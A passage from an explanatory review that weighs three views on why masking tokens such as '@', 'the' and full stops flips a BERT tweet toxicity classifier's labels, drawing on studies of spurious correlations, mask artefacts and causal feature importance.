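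This supports the shortcut view, since the effect cannot come from [MASK]. But each figure is an average over 50 words, from strong cues such as "nobody" to weak ones such as "for", so a few strong words could account for much of the effect. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the word in a sentence. The effect was weak in the smaller of their two datasets, so it may also not carry over to the tweet classifier, which learned from only 5,000 examples.

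### What chance alone would produce

In a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, some will correlate with one label by chance, even without a biased search or careless annotators. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) worked out how many to expect in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*.

Their model has two equally common labels and V uninformative tokens, each of which is as likely to occur in a text with one label as in a text with the other. Each makes up at most a share p of all tokens. They call a token spurious if, in the actual data, the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels exceeds a threshold γ. The expected number of such tokens is at least

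V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

D is the total number of tokens in the data, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The result depends heavily on p, because rarer tokens have a larger σ and chance can push them past the threshold more easily.

If the 5,000 training tweets averaged 20 tokens, D would be 100,000. Suppose 2,000 different tokens occur about ten times each, so that p is 1 in 10,000 and σ is about 0.32. A token that is 1.5 times as frequent in toxic tweets as in harmless ones has a log ratio of 0.41. The formula predicts that at least 200 of the 2,000 tokens would reach this ratio by luck alone, and that as many would be equally skewed toward harmless tweets. For a full stop that makes up one token in 20, σ is 0.014. The same skew would be 29 standard deviations from zero, so in practice luck would never produce it.

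Chance is therefore a good explanation for a rare word's correlation with toxicity. If a token as frequent as "the", "you" or the full stop has a marked correlation, it must have a systematic cause, either in how the tweets were collected and labelled or in how people write abuse. Chance correlations are more likely with the label "hate speech", because only about 290 training tweets carry it. By the same reasoning, an "&" that made up one token in 200 would have about a one in six chance of being at least 20% more common in those tweets than in the rest.

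Kuleshov and colleagues then assume that the trained model uses the tokens that correlate by chance. This is true by construction for naive Bayes, an old method that adds up one weight per word, because each weight is the log ratio. For neural networks, their evidence is an experiment in which a program searched restaurant and shop reviews for the most damaging swaps of words for near-synonyms. Replacing roughly a tenth of the words cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.7% to 33.2%, while random changes left it at 94.5%. The network clearly depended on words that readers would consider interchangeable. However, the program searched for the worst case, unlike a test that simply masks every "@".

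### How fine-tuning might create the shortcut

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism by which a neutral token becomes a cue inside the network. Pretraining places tokens with related meanings close together in the network's internal space. Fine-tuning rearranges that space to separate the labels, and a neutral word that often appears with one label moves towards the words that are real evidence for it. The classification layer then can't distinguish the neutral word from the real evidence.

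They tested this on toxicity by planting a cue in data from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites. They counted a comment as toxic if more than half of its annotators labeled it toxic. Only 8% of the comments were toxic, so they balanced the two labels and sampled 50,000 comments each for training and testing. They then filtered the training data so that every comment containing "people" was toxic, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on it.

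To find a word's neighbours, they gave the network the word by itself, averaged the final layer's vectors and looked for the vocabulary items with the most similar vectors. The neighbours of "people" included "women", "things", "person" and "citizens" before fine-tuning, and "stupidity", "idiots", "coward" and "kill" afterwards.

The team also turned this movement into a number. They took the word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest afterwards, and had a model trained without the planted link estimate how toxic each neighbour was. The "spurious score" is the average difference:

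(1/K) · Σ |f*(neighbour i before) − f*(neighbour i after)|

where K is 100 and f* is the probability of the toxic label. For "people" the score was 28.7 percentage points after training on the filtered comments and 2.8 after training on comments without the planted link.

The shortcut failed where the link was absent. The classifier's accuracy was 86.5% on test comments that shared the link, but 50.3%, no better than guessing, on comments that contained "people" but came from the unfiltered data. A model trained without the link scored 82.2% on those unfiltered comments.

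If the damage comes from moving words around, limiting the movement should prevent it. Chew and colleagues tried four ways of doing so, under the name NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"). The most successful on the comments adds a penalty to the training error for every change to the pretrained weights:

Σ (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

where θ_i⁰ is the value of a weight before fine-tuning and θ_i its current value. The others penalise changes in the output for each token, freeze the pretrained network and train only the classification layer, or freeze it and train some extra input vectors as well (prompt-tuning).

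| Training method | Accuracy, planted link present | Accuracy on comments with "people", no planted link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen network | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Prompt-tuning | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Penalty on changed weights | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Fine-tuning on data without the link | 85.2% | 82.2% |

The penalty on weights recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, though it lowered the score on the biased test set by 1.7 points, and it didn't require knowing in advance which word was the problem. Another method retrained only the final layer of the fine-tuned network, using a full dataset without the link. Even with this clean data, it reached 78.0% on the comments with "people", slightly less than the weight penalty. That is consistent with the claim that the harm is in the representations as well as the last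 layer.

The same movement occurred in the original comments, without any planting. The neighbours of "Canada" changed from "Spain", "Australia" and "Italy" to words such as "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "stupid". When the team ranked the whole vocabulary by spurious score, human annotators agreed that half of the top ten tokens for toxicity, and 43% of the top fifty, were spurious.

It is much less certain that punctuation behaves like "people" or "Canada". The planted link was perfect, and the natural examples that the team lists for toxicity have ratios of 0.76 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect link. In a separate test on product reviews, the misplacement was still visible at 0.8 but grew with the strength of the link. A full stop with a skew of a few points is far below that range. It is also so common in tweets of every label that moving it close to the insults would raise the toxicity of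 harmless tweets, and training would counteract the move. If punctuation is a shortcut, it probably makes small contributions that matter only near the decision boundary. That would fit the masking results, in which most predictions did not change when the token was masked.

One could test this directly with the neighbourhood method, by feeding the tweet classifier "@" or a colon alone before and after fine-tuning and comparing the neighbours. The comparison doesn't use [MASK], so if the neighbours shifted towards insults, that would be independent evidence of a shortcut. Retraining the classifier with the weight penalty and repeating the masking test would be less informative, since a fall in the flip rates could mean either that the shortcut had gone or that the penalty had preserved the way the pretrained network handles [MASK].

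### From correlation to use

The evidence so far shows that incidental tokens could have become correlated with labels in the corpus in many ways, and that similar models learn such correlations from other data. It doesn't show that this classifier learned them, and no count over the training data could show that. Supporting the shortcut view therefore requires the masking test.

Nobody has checked two other predictions of this view. Tokens with a larger skew in the training tweets should generally flip more labels, at least among tweets equally close to the boundary, and the direction of the flips should match the direction of the skew. The training labels and the classifier's predictions would be enough to check both. Without those comparisons, the flips are the only evidence that this particular classifier uses a shortcut, and they count as evidence only if replacing a token with [MASK]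 does nothing more than remove the token.

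## Second view: the mask itself changes the prediction

Replacing a token with [MASK] takes the token away and also puts a symbol in its place that no fine-tuning tweet contained. Let f(x) be the classifier's probability for the label it gave the original tweet, x_M the masked tweet, and x₋ an ordinary tweet that lacks the token but is otherwise the same. Then

f(x) − f(x_M) = [f(x) − f(x₋)] + [f(x₋) − f(x_M)]

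The difference f(x) − f(x₋) is the classifier's reliance on the token, and f(x₋) − f(x_M) is the effect of the placeholder. A masking test measures only their sum, f(x) − f(x_M). On the second view, many of the flips in the tweet experiment come from the placeholder. The 1.8% flip rate for random tokens partly controls for this, because those edits also inserted [MASK], but a placeholder may affect the prediction more in some positions than in others.

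### Why [MASK] is not a blank

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example of this problem. Suppose a developer fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, then measures each word's importance by masking it. The masked input is always a lone [MASK], so every score depends on the model's output for that symbol. No training example determined this output, which depends instead on the pretrained weights, the training settings and the random seed. If it were 90% positive, masking "good" would barely change the prediction, while masking "bad" would change it a great deal. The reverse would be true if it were 10% positive.

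Hase and his co-authors argue that when replacing a token changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement clearly caused the change. They therefore reject, for a single model, the earlier criticism that one cannot tell whether a model fails on unfamiliar inputs because it lost information or because the input looks strange. They object instead to how people interpret the result. Readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, so a score that partly reflects the random seed misleads them. In the case of the tweets, masking "the" did change labels, but this doesn't show that the classifier learned to use "the" from its training tweets.

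An input containing only [MASK] overstates the problem for tweets, where many other tokens remain. BERT also saw many masked tokens in pretraining, but fine-tuning then changed its weights without any check on how it handled [MASK]. Fine-tuning several classifiers from different random seeds would show how much this matters. If the flips came from whatever each run did to [MASK], different tweets would flip in each run. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no such comparison for their ten suspected cues.

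### What a gap does to a sentence

Masking "is" removes the verb, and masking a full stop can remove the boundary between two sentences. The classifier then labels a kind of text that was absent from its fine-tuning data.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, studied how networks behave when most of a text is removed. Their program estimated each word's importance by how much the model's confidence fell without it. It repeatedly deleted the least important word and recalculated, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. This reduced a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on to the word "did", while the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

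The team ran the procedure on three tasks. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had got right and asked crowd workers to answer from the full and the reduced texts.

| Task | Average words left | Human accuracy, full text | Human accuracy, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about an image | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentence pairs, "follows" | 1.5 | 76.4% | 27.7% |
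| Sentence pairs, "neither" | 1.5 | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 1.5 | 76.2% | 60.6% |

(The figures for questions about a passage are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, and 1.5 is the average for all sentence pairs.) The workers had almost no preference between the reduced text and a version that kept the same number of words, chosen at random.

A model's confidence on damaged text is therefore poor evidence that the remaining words justify its answer. But the result also counts against the second view. If damage alone were enough to change predictions, these models could not have kept their answers with only one or two words left. The program did choose the deletions least likely to change the answer, and the models were older than BERT, so the comparison with tweets is loose. The instability of the importance scores is more directly relevant,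 because it suggests that a score measured on a damaged sentence may not apply to the intact one. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the program deleted one other, supposedly unimportant word.

Small changes of wording can flip labels even without a placeholder. On their reading-comprehension task, Pezeshkpour and colleagues changed questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?" to the slightly ungrammatical "Is X and Y the same?", which has the same meaning. This flipped 10% of the answers, about as many as masking "@" did in tweets. When they asked whether X was different from Y, which should have reversed every answer, only 23% flipped. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the result shows that an edit can flip 10% of answers without removing anything of substance.

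A mask can also have too little effect. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, masked words in toxic sentences until a classifier's toxicity score fell below 0.25. One result was "you're a complete [MASK] if that's what you think", which most people would still recognise as an insult. Their classifier was an older design with one fixed vector per word. BERT is trained to predict missing words, so it may recover much of what a mask hides.

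### Other ways to hide a word

An experimenter who distrusts [MASK] has several alternatives. The table applies them to the word "the" in the invented tweet from the beginning.

| Method | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| [MASK] token | @sam you left [MASK] gate open again. |
| Deletion | @sam you left gate open again. |
| Zero vector | the full sequence, with a list of zeros in place of the numbers for "the" |
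| Attention mask | the full sequence, but no other token can draw information from "the" |
| Filling in | several tweets with "the gate", "your gate", "my gate" and so on, weighted by how likely each word is |

Hase and colleagues compared all five methods. They trained BERT and RoBERTa with ten random seeds each on sentence pairs and on sentences from film reviews, then hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Every method hid the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. [MASK] and the attention mask lowered accuracy the least. With BERT on film reviews, accuracy was up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with [MASK]. With RoBERTa on the same task, it was up to 4.7 points lower with deletion than with the attention mask. The method Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose is therefore one of the two least disruptive, at least when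 many tokens are hidden. Hase and colleagues did not test hiding a single full stop.

Filling in did worst, often by more than 10 points. That is surprising, because its purpose is to avoid strange inputs. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed it because replacing a token with a fixed value produces sentences unlike the training data, which leads to misleading interpretations. The method averages the classifier's output over possible replacements w:

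f̄ = Σ p(w | rest of the text) · f(x with w)

A second BERT model supplies the probabilities p. The poor result is probably related to how much text is hidden. When 80% of a sentence is missing, the second model generates most of the sentence, and the correct label may change. This should rarely happen when only one token is missing.

Filling in has another weakness for incidental tokens. One of the possible replacements is the original token itself, which contributes nothing to the difference between f(x) and f̄. If the second model gives the original token a probability q, the difference cannot exceed 1 − q. For example, if it gives "the" a 90% probability of being the missing word before "gate", the measured effect is at most 10 percentage points, even if the classifier's output depends entirely on that word. The method measures what a token adds to the rest of the sentence, and a predictable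 token adds little, so a low score for "the" would not rule out that the classifier uses it as a shortcut.

Some of the suspect tokens can be tested with simpler edits that leave an ordinary tweet. People often omit the last full stop, so deleting it produces nothing unusual. An experimenter could also write "&" as "and", turn "!" into a full stop, or drop the "@" and keep the name. If the flip rates stayed near 10% under these edits, the placeholder could not be causing the flips. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report results only for [MASK].

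### Training the classifier on masked text

Another solution is to train the model on masked text. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, which had the same label but kept only between 5% and 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary test data by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On text with hidden tokens, it raised BERT's accuracy by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of hiding tokens almost disappeared. The same tokens were hidden with and without the extra training, so the ordinary models must have lost those points because the input was strange or because they lacked practice with fragments, not because information was missing.

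They also measured how this training changes importance scores. A search program looked for the tokens whose removal by attention mask most reduced the model's confidence, removing 5% to 50% of the text. The table gives the average fall in confidence, in percentage points.

| Task | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 72.8 | 47.8 |
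| Findings of medical trials | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| Reading comprehension over several sentences | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Fact checking | 37.7 | 24.1 |

On four of the five tasks, the fall shrank by about a third. Someone who holds the second view could take this as a rough estimate of how much a masking test exaggerates. But the estimate may not apply to tweets. The exception was sentence pairs, which average 25 tokens, and tweets are closer to these in length than to the passages of several hundred tokens in most of the other tasks. The training may also have changed what the model relies on. It rewards the model for giving the same label when most of the words are gone, which could lead it to spread its reliance over many tokens. A lower flip rate after such training would therefore not prove that the original classifier's flips came from the mask.

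### The film-rating test

Removing a cue can also understate how much a model relies on it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found this with numerical ratings in film reviews, such as "8/10". They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and made three kinds of edits to 100 test reviews that contained a rating.

| Edit | Share of labels that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove the rating | 9% |
| Replace rating r with 10 − r | 34% |
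| Put 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

A simple model explains the gap. Let r be the rating's push towards the predicted label and w the push from everything else in the review, and suppose that the label holds as long as r + w is above zero. If r is 2 and w is 1, removing the rating leaves 1, and the label stays. Reversing the rating leaves −1, and the label flips. In general, removal flips the label only if the words point the other way, while reversal flips it whenever the rating outweighs the words. Removal misses every review in which the words and the rating agree, however much the model relies on the rating. (Some of the flips after a reversal may be reasonable, since a person would also hesitate over a glowing review that ended in 1/10.)

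This supports the shortcut view in one respect, because it means a low flip rate does not show low reliance. But it also makes the tweet results harder to believe. Masking "the" flipped 12.7% of tweets and masking a full stop flipped 12.1%, both more than removing an explicit verdict on the film. In the simple model, masking "the" could flip a label only if the rest of the tweet already favoured another label. If [MASK] itself shifted the prediction, it could flip any tweet close to the boundary, even if the classifier did not rely on "the".

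The comparison is not exact, because reviews from this source average 231 tokens, according to Ravuru and Srivastava, so one token has less weight there than in a tweet. With only 100 reviews, a measured 9% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 16%. Most incidental tokens have no opposite to swap in, but an experimenter could insert an "@" or a colon into tweets that lack one and see whether the toxic probability rises. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no insertion test.

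### A reply from rewritten comments

If the placeholder and the broken sentence cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to rewrite the text so that it reads normally without the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava did this on a large scale with their four-stage program UNMASK, on tasks that included toxicity in Civil Comments data.

1. **Proposing patterns.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of 40 comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be spurious. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any comment. On the toxicity data it produced 1,695 candidates.

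2. **Filtering them.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and the program merges duplicates. It then tests whether each of the remaining 223 patterns is associated with a label, first on 70% of a sample of 5,000 comments and again on the other 30%. A pattern passes only if it raises the odds of the label by at least half in both parts. The program ranks the survivors by strength, frequency and precision, and keeps the top ten.

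3. **Testing the classifier.** The program first looks at comments that contain the pattern but have the other label. For frequent "you", these are harmless comments with many uses of the word. If the classifier calls them toxic more often than it does comments without the pattern, GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average change in its probability for the label, p(rewritten) − p(original), is a fall of more than 3 points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

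4. **Retraining.** The program uses the same code to sort training comments into groups, with and without each pattern, and retrains the classifier on equal numbers from each group.

Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns. The table shows the change in the probability of toxicity, in percentage points, for six of them.

| Pattern removed | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 | −65.6 |
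| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 | −51.0 |
| Terms for sexual orientation | −49.4 | −47.6 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 | −42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 |
| Interjections and exclamatory words | −24.3 | −28.4 |

These texts contain no [MASK] and should be grammatical, so the out-of-distribution objection mostly doesn't apply to them. Rewriting by a language model doesn't seem to change BERT's predictions much by itself, either. When the same procedure removed words of praise and blame in the film-review experiments, the probabilities moved by less than one point on average. A fall of 40 points for a pronoun therefore seems at first to be far stronger evidence of reliance than a flip rate of 13.6% under masking.

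### What the rewriting removed

The size of the fall is misleading because UNMASK usually removed several patterns at once. For example, the invented comment "Wow, you people are idiots, and you know it, and you don't care" contains an interjection, repeated "you" and a derogatory term. The default procedure asks GPT-4o to remove all three, and if the toxic probability then falls by 60 points, all 60 count toward the average for each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are upper bounds on the contribution of any one pattern. Much of the 39.7-point fall for "you" may come from removing insults in the same edit.

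They also ran a stricter test on the toxicity data, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern and preserved the others. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed, including frequent "you", while interjections failed with a p-value of 0.068. They do not report the size of each effect. For "you", we can safely conclude that BERT relies on its frequent use to some extent, but the effect could be anywhere from a few points to 40.

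It matters even more whether the rewritten comments were still toxic, because if GPT-4o turned abuse into polite criticism, the classifier's lower probability was correct. Ravuru and Srivastava chose Qwen3-32B as the judge after testing it on sentence pairs, where its judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators in 80.3% of 1,350 cases. They report no such test for toxicity, but they did audit the finished edits on both tasks. One reviewer read 50 rewritten comments from the toxicity data, five for each pattern, and found that 49 had kept their label. On sentence pairs, 45 of 50 had.

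That is reassuring about the labels, though five comments are little evidence about "you". But a comment can keep its label and still become much milder. If the label follows the majority of annotators, as in Chew and colleagues' version of these data, an edit could reduce the share who found a comment toxic from 95% to 55% without changing the label. A classifier that predicted that share perfectly would then lower its probability by 40 points. To rule this out, annotators would have to rate how toxic each comment was before and after the edit.

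The result for "idiot" and "stupid" gives a reason to suspect such softening. Ravuru and Srivastava argue that sentiment words had tiny effects because they are what the task measures. By that reasoning, insults should have had tiny effects on toxicity too, but removing them had the largest effect of all. Toxicity classifiers may depend on particular words much more than sentiment classifiers do. Or it may be harder to remove an insult without weakening the comment than to praise a film in other words. The paper includes no rewritten toxic comments, so it is hard to judge between these explanations.

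Its example from the sentence pairs shows that an edit can also remove too little. GPT-4o had to remove negation from a sentence about temples in Nepal, and replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The code accepted this because "cannot" was not on its list of negations. If similar substitutes went undetected in the comments, they would bias the reported effects downward.

### What retraining achieved

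For the last stage, deep feature reweighting (DFR) worked best on toxicity. It freezes the network and retrains only the classification layer on the balanced groups, where a pattern such as frequent "you" no longer predicts the label. Ravuru and Srivastava judged the result by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among 16 groups of test comments, divided by label and by which of eight identities they mentioned.

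| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Retrained classification layer (DFR) | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Whole network retrained on the same groups | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination with a model that sees only the patterns | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| Erasing the patterns from the network's vectors | 65.4% | 64.6% |

With BERT, DFR reduced average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used groups labelled by hand reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, so the automatic patterns worked about as well as human labels. They also did better than single words chosen by PMI, all ten of which were insults. DFR reached only 68.2% with these words, even after they passed UNMASK's statistical filter. But the ranking depends on the retraining method. When the team combined the classifier with a model given only the patterns, the PMI words gave 69.3% and UNMASK's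 patterns 66.0%. UNMASK's patterns made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities and less accurate on toxic ones.

These gains are weak evidence about pronouns or interjections, because all 16 groups involve identities and six of the ten patterns contain identity terms, which probably account for much of the improvement. Leaving interjections out of the retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, but results varied by two to three points between training runs.

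Of the ten tokens that Pezeshkpour and colleagues suspected in tweets, UNMASK's final patterns cover only "you" and, among the racial terms, "white". GPT-4o's instructions suggested looking for patterns such as punctuation density, but none of the final ten patterns involves punctuation. That is weak evidence that punctuation doesn't matter, since the program discarded many patterns that might have affected the classifier, and comments on news sites have no retweet headers. There is still no test with naturally rewritten text for "@", the colon or the full stop. The test for "you" makes it likely that the classifier relies on the word to some extent, but not that this reliance is a mistake.

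## Third view: some of these tokens carry real information

Relying on "you" is a mistake only if the word doesn't help a careful reader judge whether a post is abusive. On the third view, some of the masked tokens do help, so even a good classifier would change some of its labels without them.

### What the tokens do in abusive posts

Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, sort abusive posts by whether they attack a specific person or a group, and by whether the abuse is explicit or implicit. Writers single out a specific person by giving a name, tagging a username or using a pronoun, as in "Go kill yourself". Waseem and colleagues call features that identify the target crucial for detecting this kind of abuse, and they list mentions first. Three of the four had also worked on the tweet corpus, so people who built the data thought an "@" could be useful evidence.

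Exclamation marks can carry information too. One of their examples of implicit abuse praises the intelligence of a beauty pageant contestant who had just given a poor answer, and ends in six exclamation marks. Every word is complimentary, so the marks are one of the few signs that the writer may be sarcastic, although a sincere admirer could have typed them too.

"White" and "trash" are the most obviously informative of these tokens, since together they form an insult. Davidson and colleagues describe a tweet, addressed to two politicians by their handles, that said white people needed weapons against "subhuman trash". Their annotators had missed the hate speech, but their classifier caught it. The tweet contains four of the ten suspected cues ("@", "white", "the" and "trash"), and at least "white" and "trash" help show that it is racist. But the harmless tweets that the classifier flagged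 also tended to mention race, sexuality or other social categories.

These are examples, and neither paper counts how often handles, pronouns or exclamation marks occur in abusive and harmless posts. The closest figures are for agreement between annotators. Waseem and colleagues report 93% agreement for cyberbullying, and scores of about 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. They suspect that cyberbullying is easier to judge because it has an identifiable victim. If so, signs of who is being addressed would be relevant to human judgment. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.60 to 0.80 scores are kappa scores, which correct for the agreement expected by chance.

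### Systems that counted punctuation on purpose

Before networks such as BERT, developers chose a classifier's features by hand, and several chose punctuation. Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016), in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, built a detector for comments on Yahoo's finance and news pages. They thought messy spelling might itself be a useful signal, whereas an earlier system had corrected it before looking for abuse. Their 13 "linguistic" features included the total number of punctuation marks, separate counts of full stops, question marks, quotation marks and repeated punctuation, and counts of capital letters, web addresses, polite words and blacklisted insults.

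The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of flagged comments that are abusive with the share of abusive comments that the system catches. The last column covers a larger set of finance comments from an earlier study.

| Features used | Finance | News | Earlier finance set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklist alone | 0.539 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Linguistic group, including punctuation | 0.558 | 0.601 | 0.512 |
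| Sequences of three to five characters | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| All features | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.783 |

The linguistic group already contains a count of blacklisted words, so comparing it with the blacklist gives a rough idea of what the other 12 entries add. With them, the score rises by 0.019 on finance comments and 0.079 on news comments, but falls by 0.025 on the earlier set. Punctuation can account for only part of these differences. Nobata and colleagues did not test the system without its punctuation counts, and removing them might have changed the score very little, because the character sequences can also include punctuation.

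Davidson and colleagues built a tweet classifier that counted hashtags, web addresses, mentions and retweets. They used a form of regression to discard features with little predictive value, but they do not report whether they kept the mention counts. A later thesis, *Feature Selection in Aggressive Comment Detection*, used 68 features covering punctuation, grammar and style to look for patterns that don't depend on a particular vocabulary. The developers of all three systems clearly expected such features to help, but it is still unknown whether punctuation did so in the Yahoo and tweet systems.

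### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use the word "spurious" for two different things. The name "Spielberg" in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is favourable. The word "not" is relevant, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself. To separate the two cases, they borrow a pair of measures from the theory of causation. For a feature x and a label y, these are

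PN = p(label is no longer y after replacing x | the text contains x and has label y)

PS = p(label becomes y after adding x | the text lacks x and has another label)

PN is the probability of necessity and PS is the probability of sufficiency. The label here is the correct one that a competent reader would give, not the classifier's prediction. "Spielberg" scores low on both measures, while "not" has a high PN and a low PS.

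A reader would call the invented tweet "you are trash" offensive. Suppose that the words most likely to fit in place of "you" are "they" (50%), "these" (30%) and "we" (20%). "They are trash" is still offensive, but "these are trash" could be about a pair of headphones, and "we are trash" is a self-deprecating joke. The PN of "you" in this tweet is then 0.5. Its PS in other tweets is close to zero, because adding "you" to a tweet like "left the gate open again" doesn't make it offensive.

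The two measures are averages over many texts. Joshi and colleagues estimated PN for three features of sentence pairs, using 20 randomly sampled examples. They used a model related to BERT to replace the feature with something else that fitted, then labelled the results themselves.

| Feature | Estimated PN |
|---|---|
| Negation | 0.8 |
| Word overlap between the two sentences | 0.7 |
| Punctuation | 0 |

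The zero has little bearing on punctuation in tweets. The team had added "!!" to the sentence pairs so that 90% of the pairs with the mark had the label "neither". A mark that a program inserts for an experiment can't affect the meaning, but a person who types "!" after an insult may mean something by it. The sample is also too small to detect effects of the size seen in the masking test. If replacing a feature changed the correct label in 10% of texts, 20 examples would still show no change about 12% of the time.

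Joshi and colleagues then tried to erase features from a network's internal vectors. Accuracy on the main task fell sharply when they erased word overlap, but not when they erased the "!!". If erasing "you" in a similar test made a classifier worse on tweets gathered without a list of slurs, the word would be carrying real information.

A masking test is like measuring PN, except that it records the classifier's label instead of the correct one. The flips for "you" would be right if careful annotators changed their labels on the same tweets when the word was replaced. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, makes a related distinction between two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the analyst changes something believed to be irrelevant and expects the prediction to stay the same. In a sensitivity test, the analyst makes the smallest change that should reverse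 the correct label and expects the prediction to change too. Pezeshkpour and colleagues treated all ten tokens as cases for an invariance test, which assumes that "trash" and "you" are irrelevant to the correct label, though this is disputed.

The correct answer also depends on the label. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) applies the two measures to the predictions of six classifiers, three trained to recognise hate speech and three to recognise abuse in general. Words for groups of people were more necessary for a verdict of hate speech than for one of abuse, as they should be, since an insult can be abusive whoever it is aimed at. By the same logic, hiding "white" in "white trash" could reasonably change the verdict from "hate speech" to "offensive". However, in five of the six classifiers, the word "Muslims" was close to sufficient for a verdict of hate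 speech or abuse even in a neutral text, which is the error that worries critics of these models.

### Correlation and influence can come apart

The theory of competency problems treats every correlation between a single token and a label as spurious, so it would reject all ten tokens. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this lumps together very different cases. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. But we can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

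He makes the point precisely with a toy world in which every review is about pizza or sushi. The table gives the probability of each kind of review.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

Among pizza reviews, the favourable share is (1 + α)/2, or 70% if α is 0.4, so "pizza" helps predict the label. Yet swapping "pizza" for "sushi" in a review never changes whether it is favourable. The correlation is therefore spurious in the causal sense, and it may vanish on a site whose users prefer sushi.

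Word counts can also show no association between a word and the label even when the label depends on that word. Suppose half of the favourable reviews say "was great" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while half of the unfavourable reviews say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't great". Negation is then equally common under both labels, and so is each kind of adjective. Neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label alone, but removing the negation always reverses the label.

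Eisenstein concludes that identifying a harmful correlation requires knowledge of the subject. In the tweets, an "@" in a retweet header is like "pizza", because the content would be the same if the tweet quoted someone else. "You" is more like the negated verb, because it expresses no hostility itself but can determine whom a hostile word applies to. This comparison is based on how English works, and nobody has checked it against annotated tweets.

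### The cost of removing every cue

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that developers can't end the dispute by balancing the training data until no token predicts a label. In their smallest example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise "very good" as positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would leave nothing for a model to learn from these four phrases. Balancing every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, removes every pattern that a model could learn.

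The phrase "white trash" poses the same difficulty. Balancing "white" and "trash" separately would leave the phrase tied to toxicity, but balancing the phrase itself would keep the model from learning that it is an insult.

They also think some correlations are worth keeping. Writers leave out most of the context, so readers rely on default meanings, such as the assumption that a person who receives a gift is happy. Defaults matter a good deal in this corpus because tweets are short and the annotators saw them without the surrounding conversation. If a tweet contains an insult and the word "you", it is sensible to assume by default that the writer is insulting the reader, even though the two may be friends joking.

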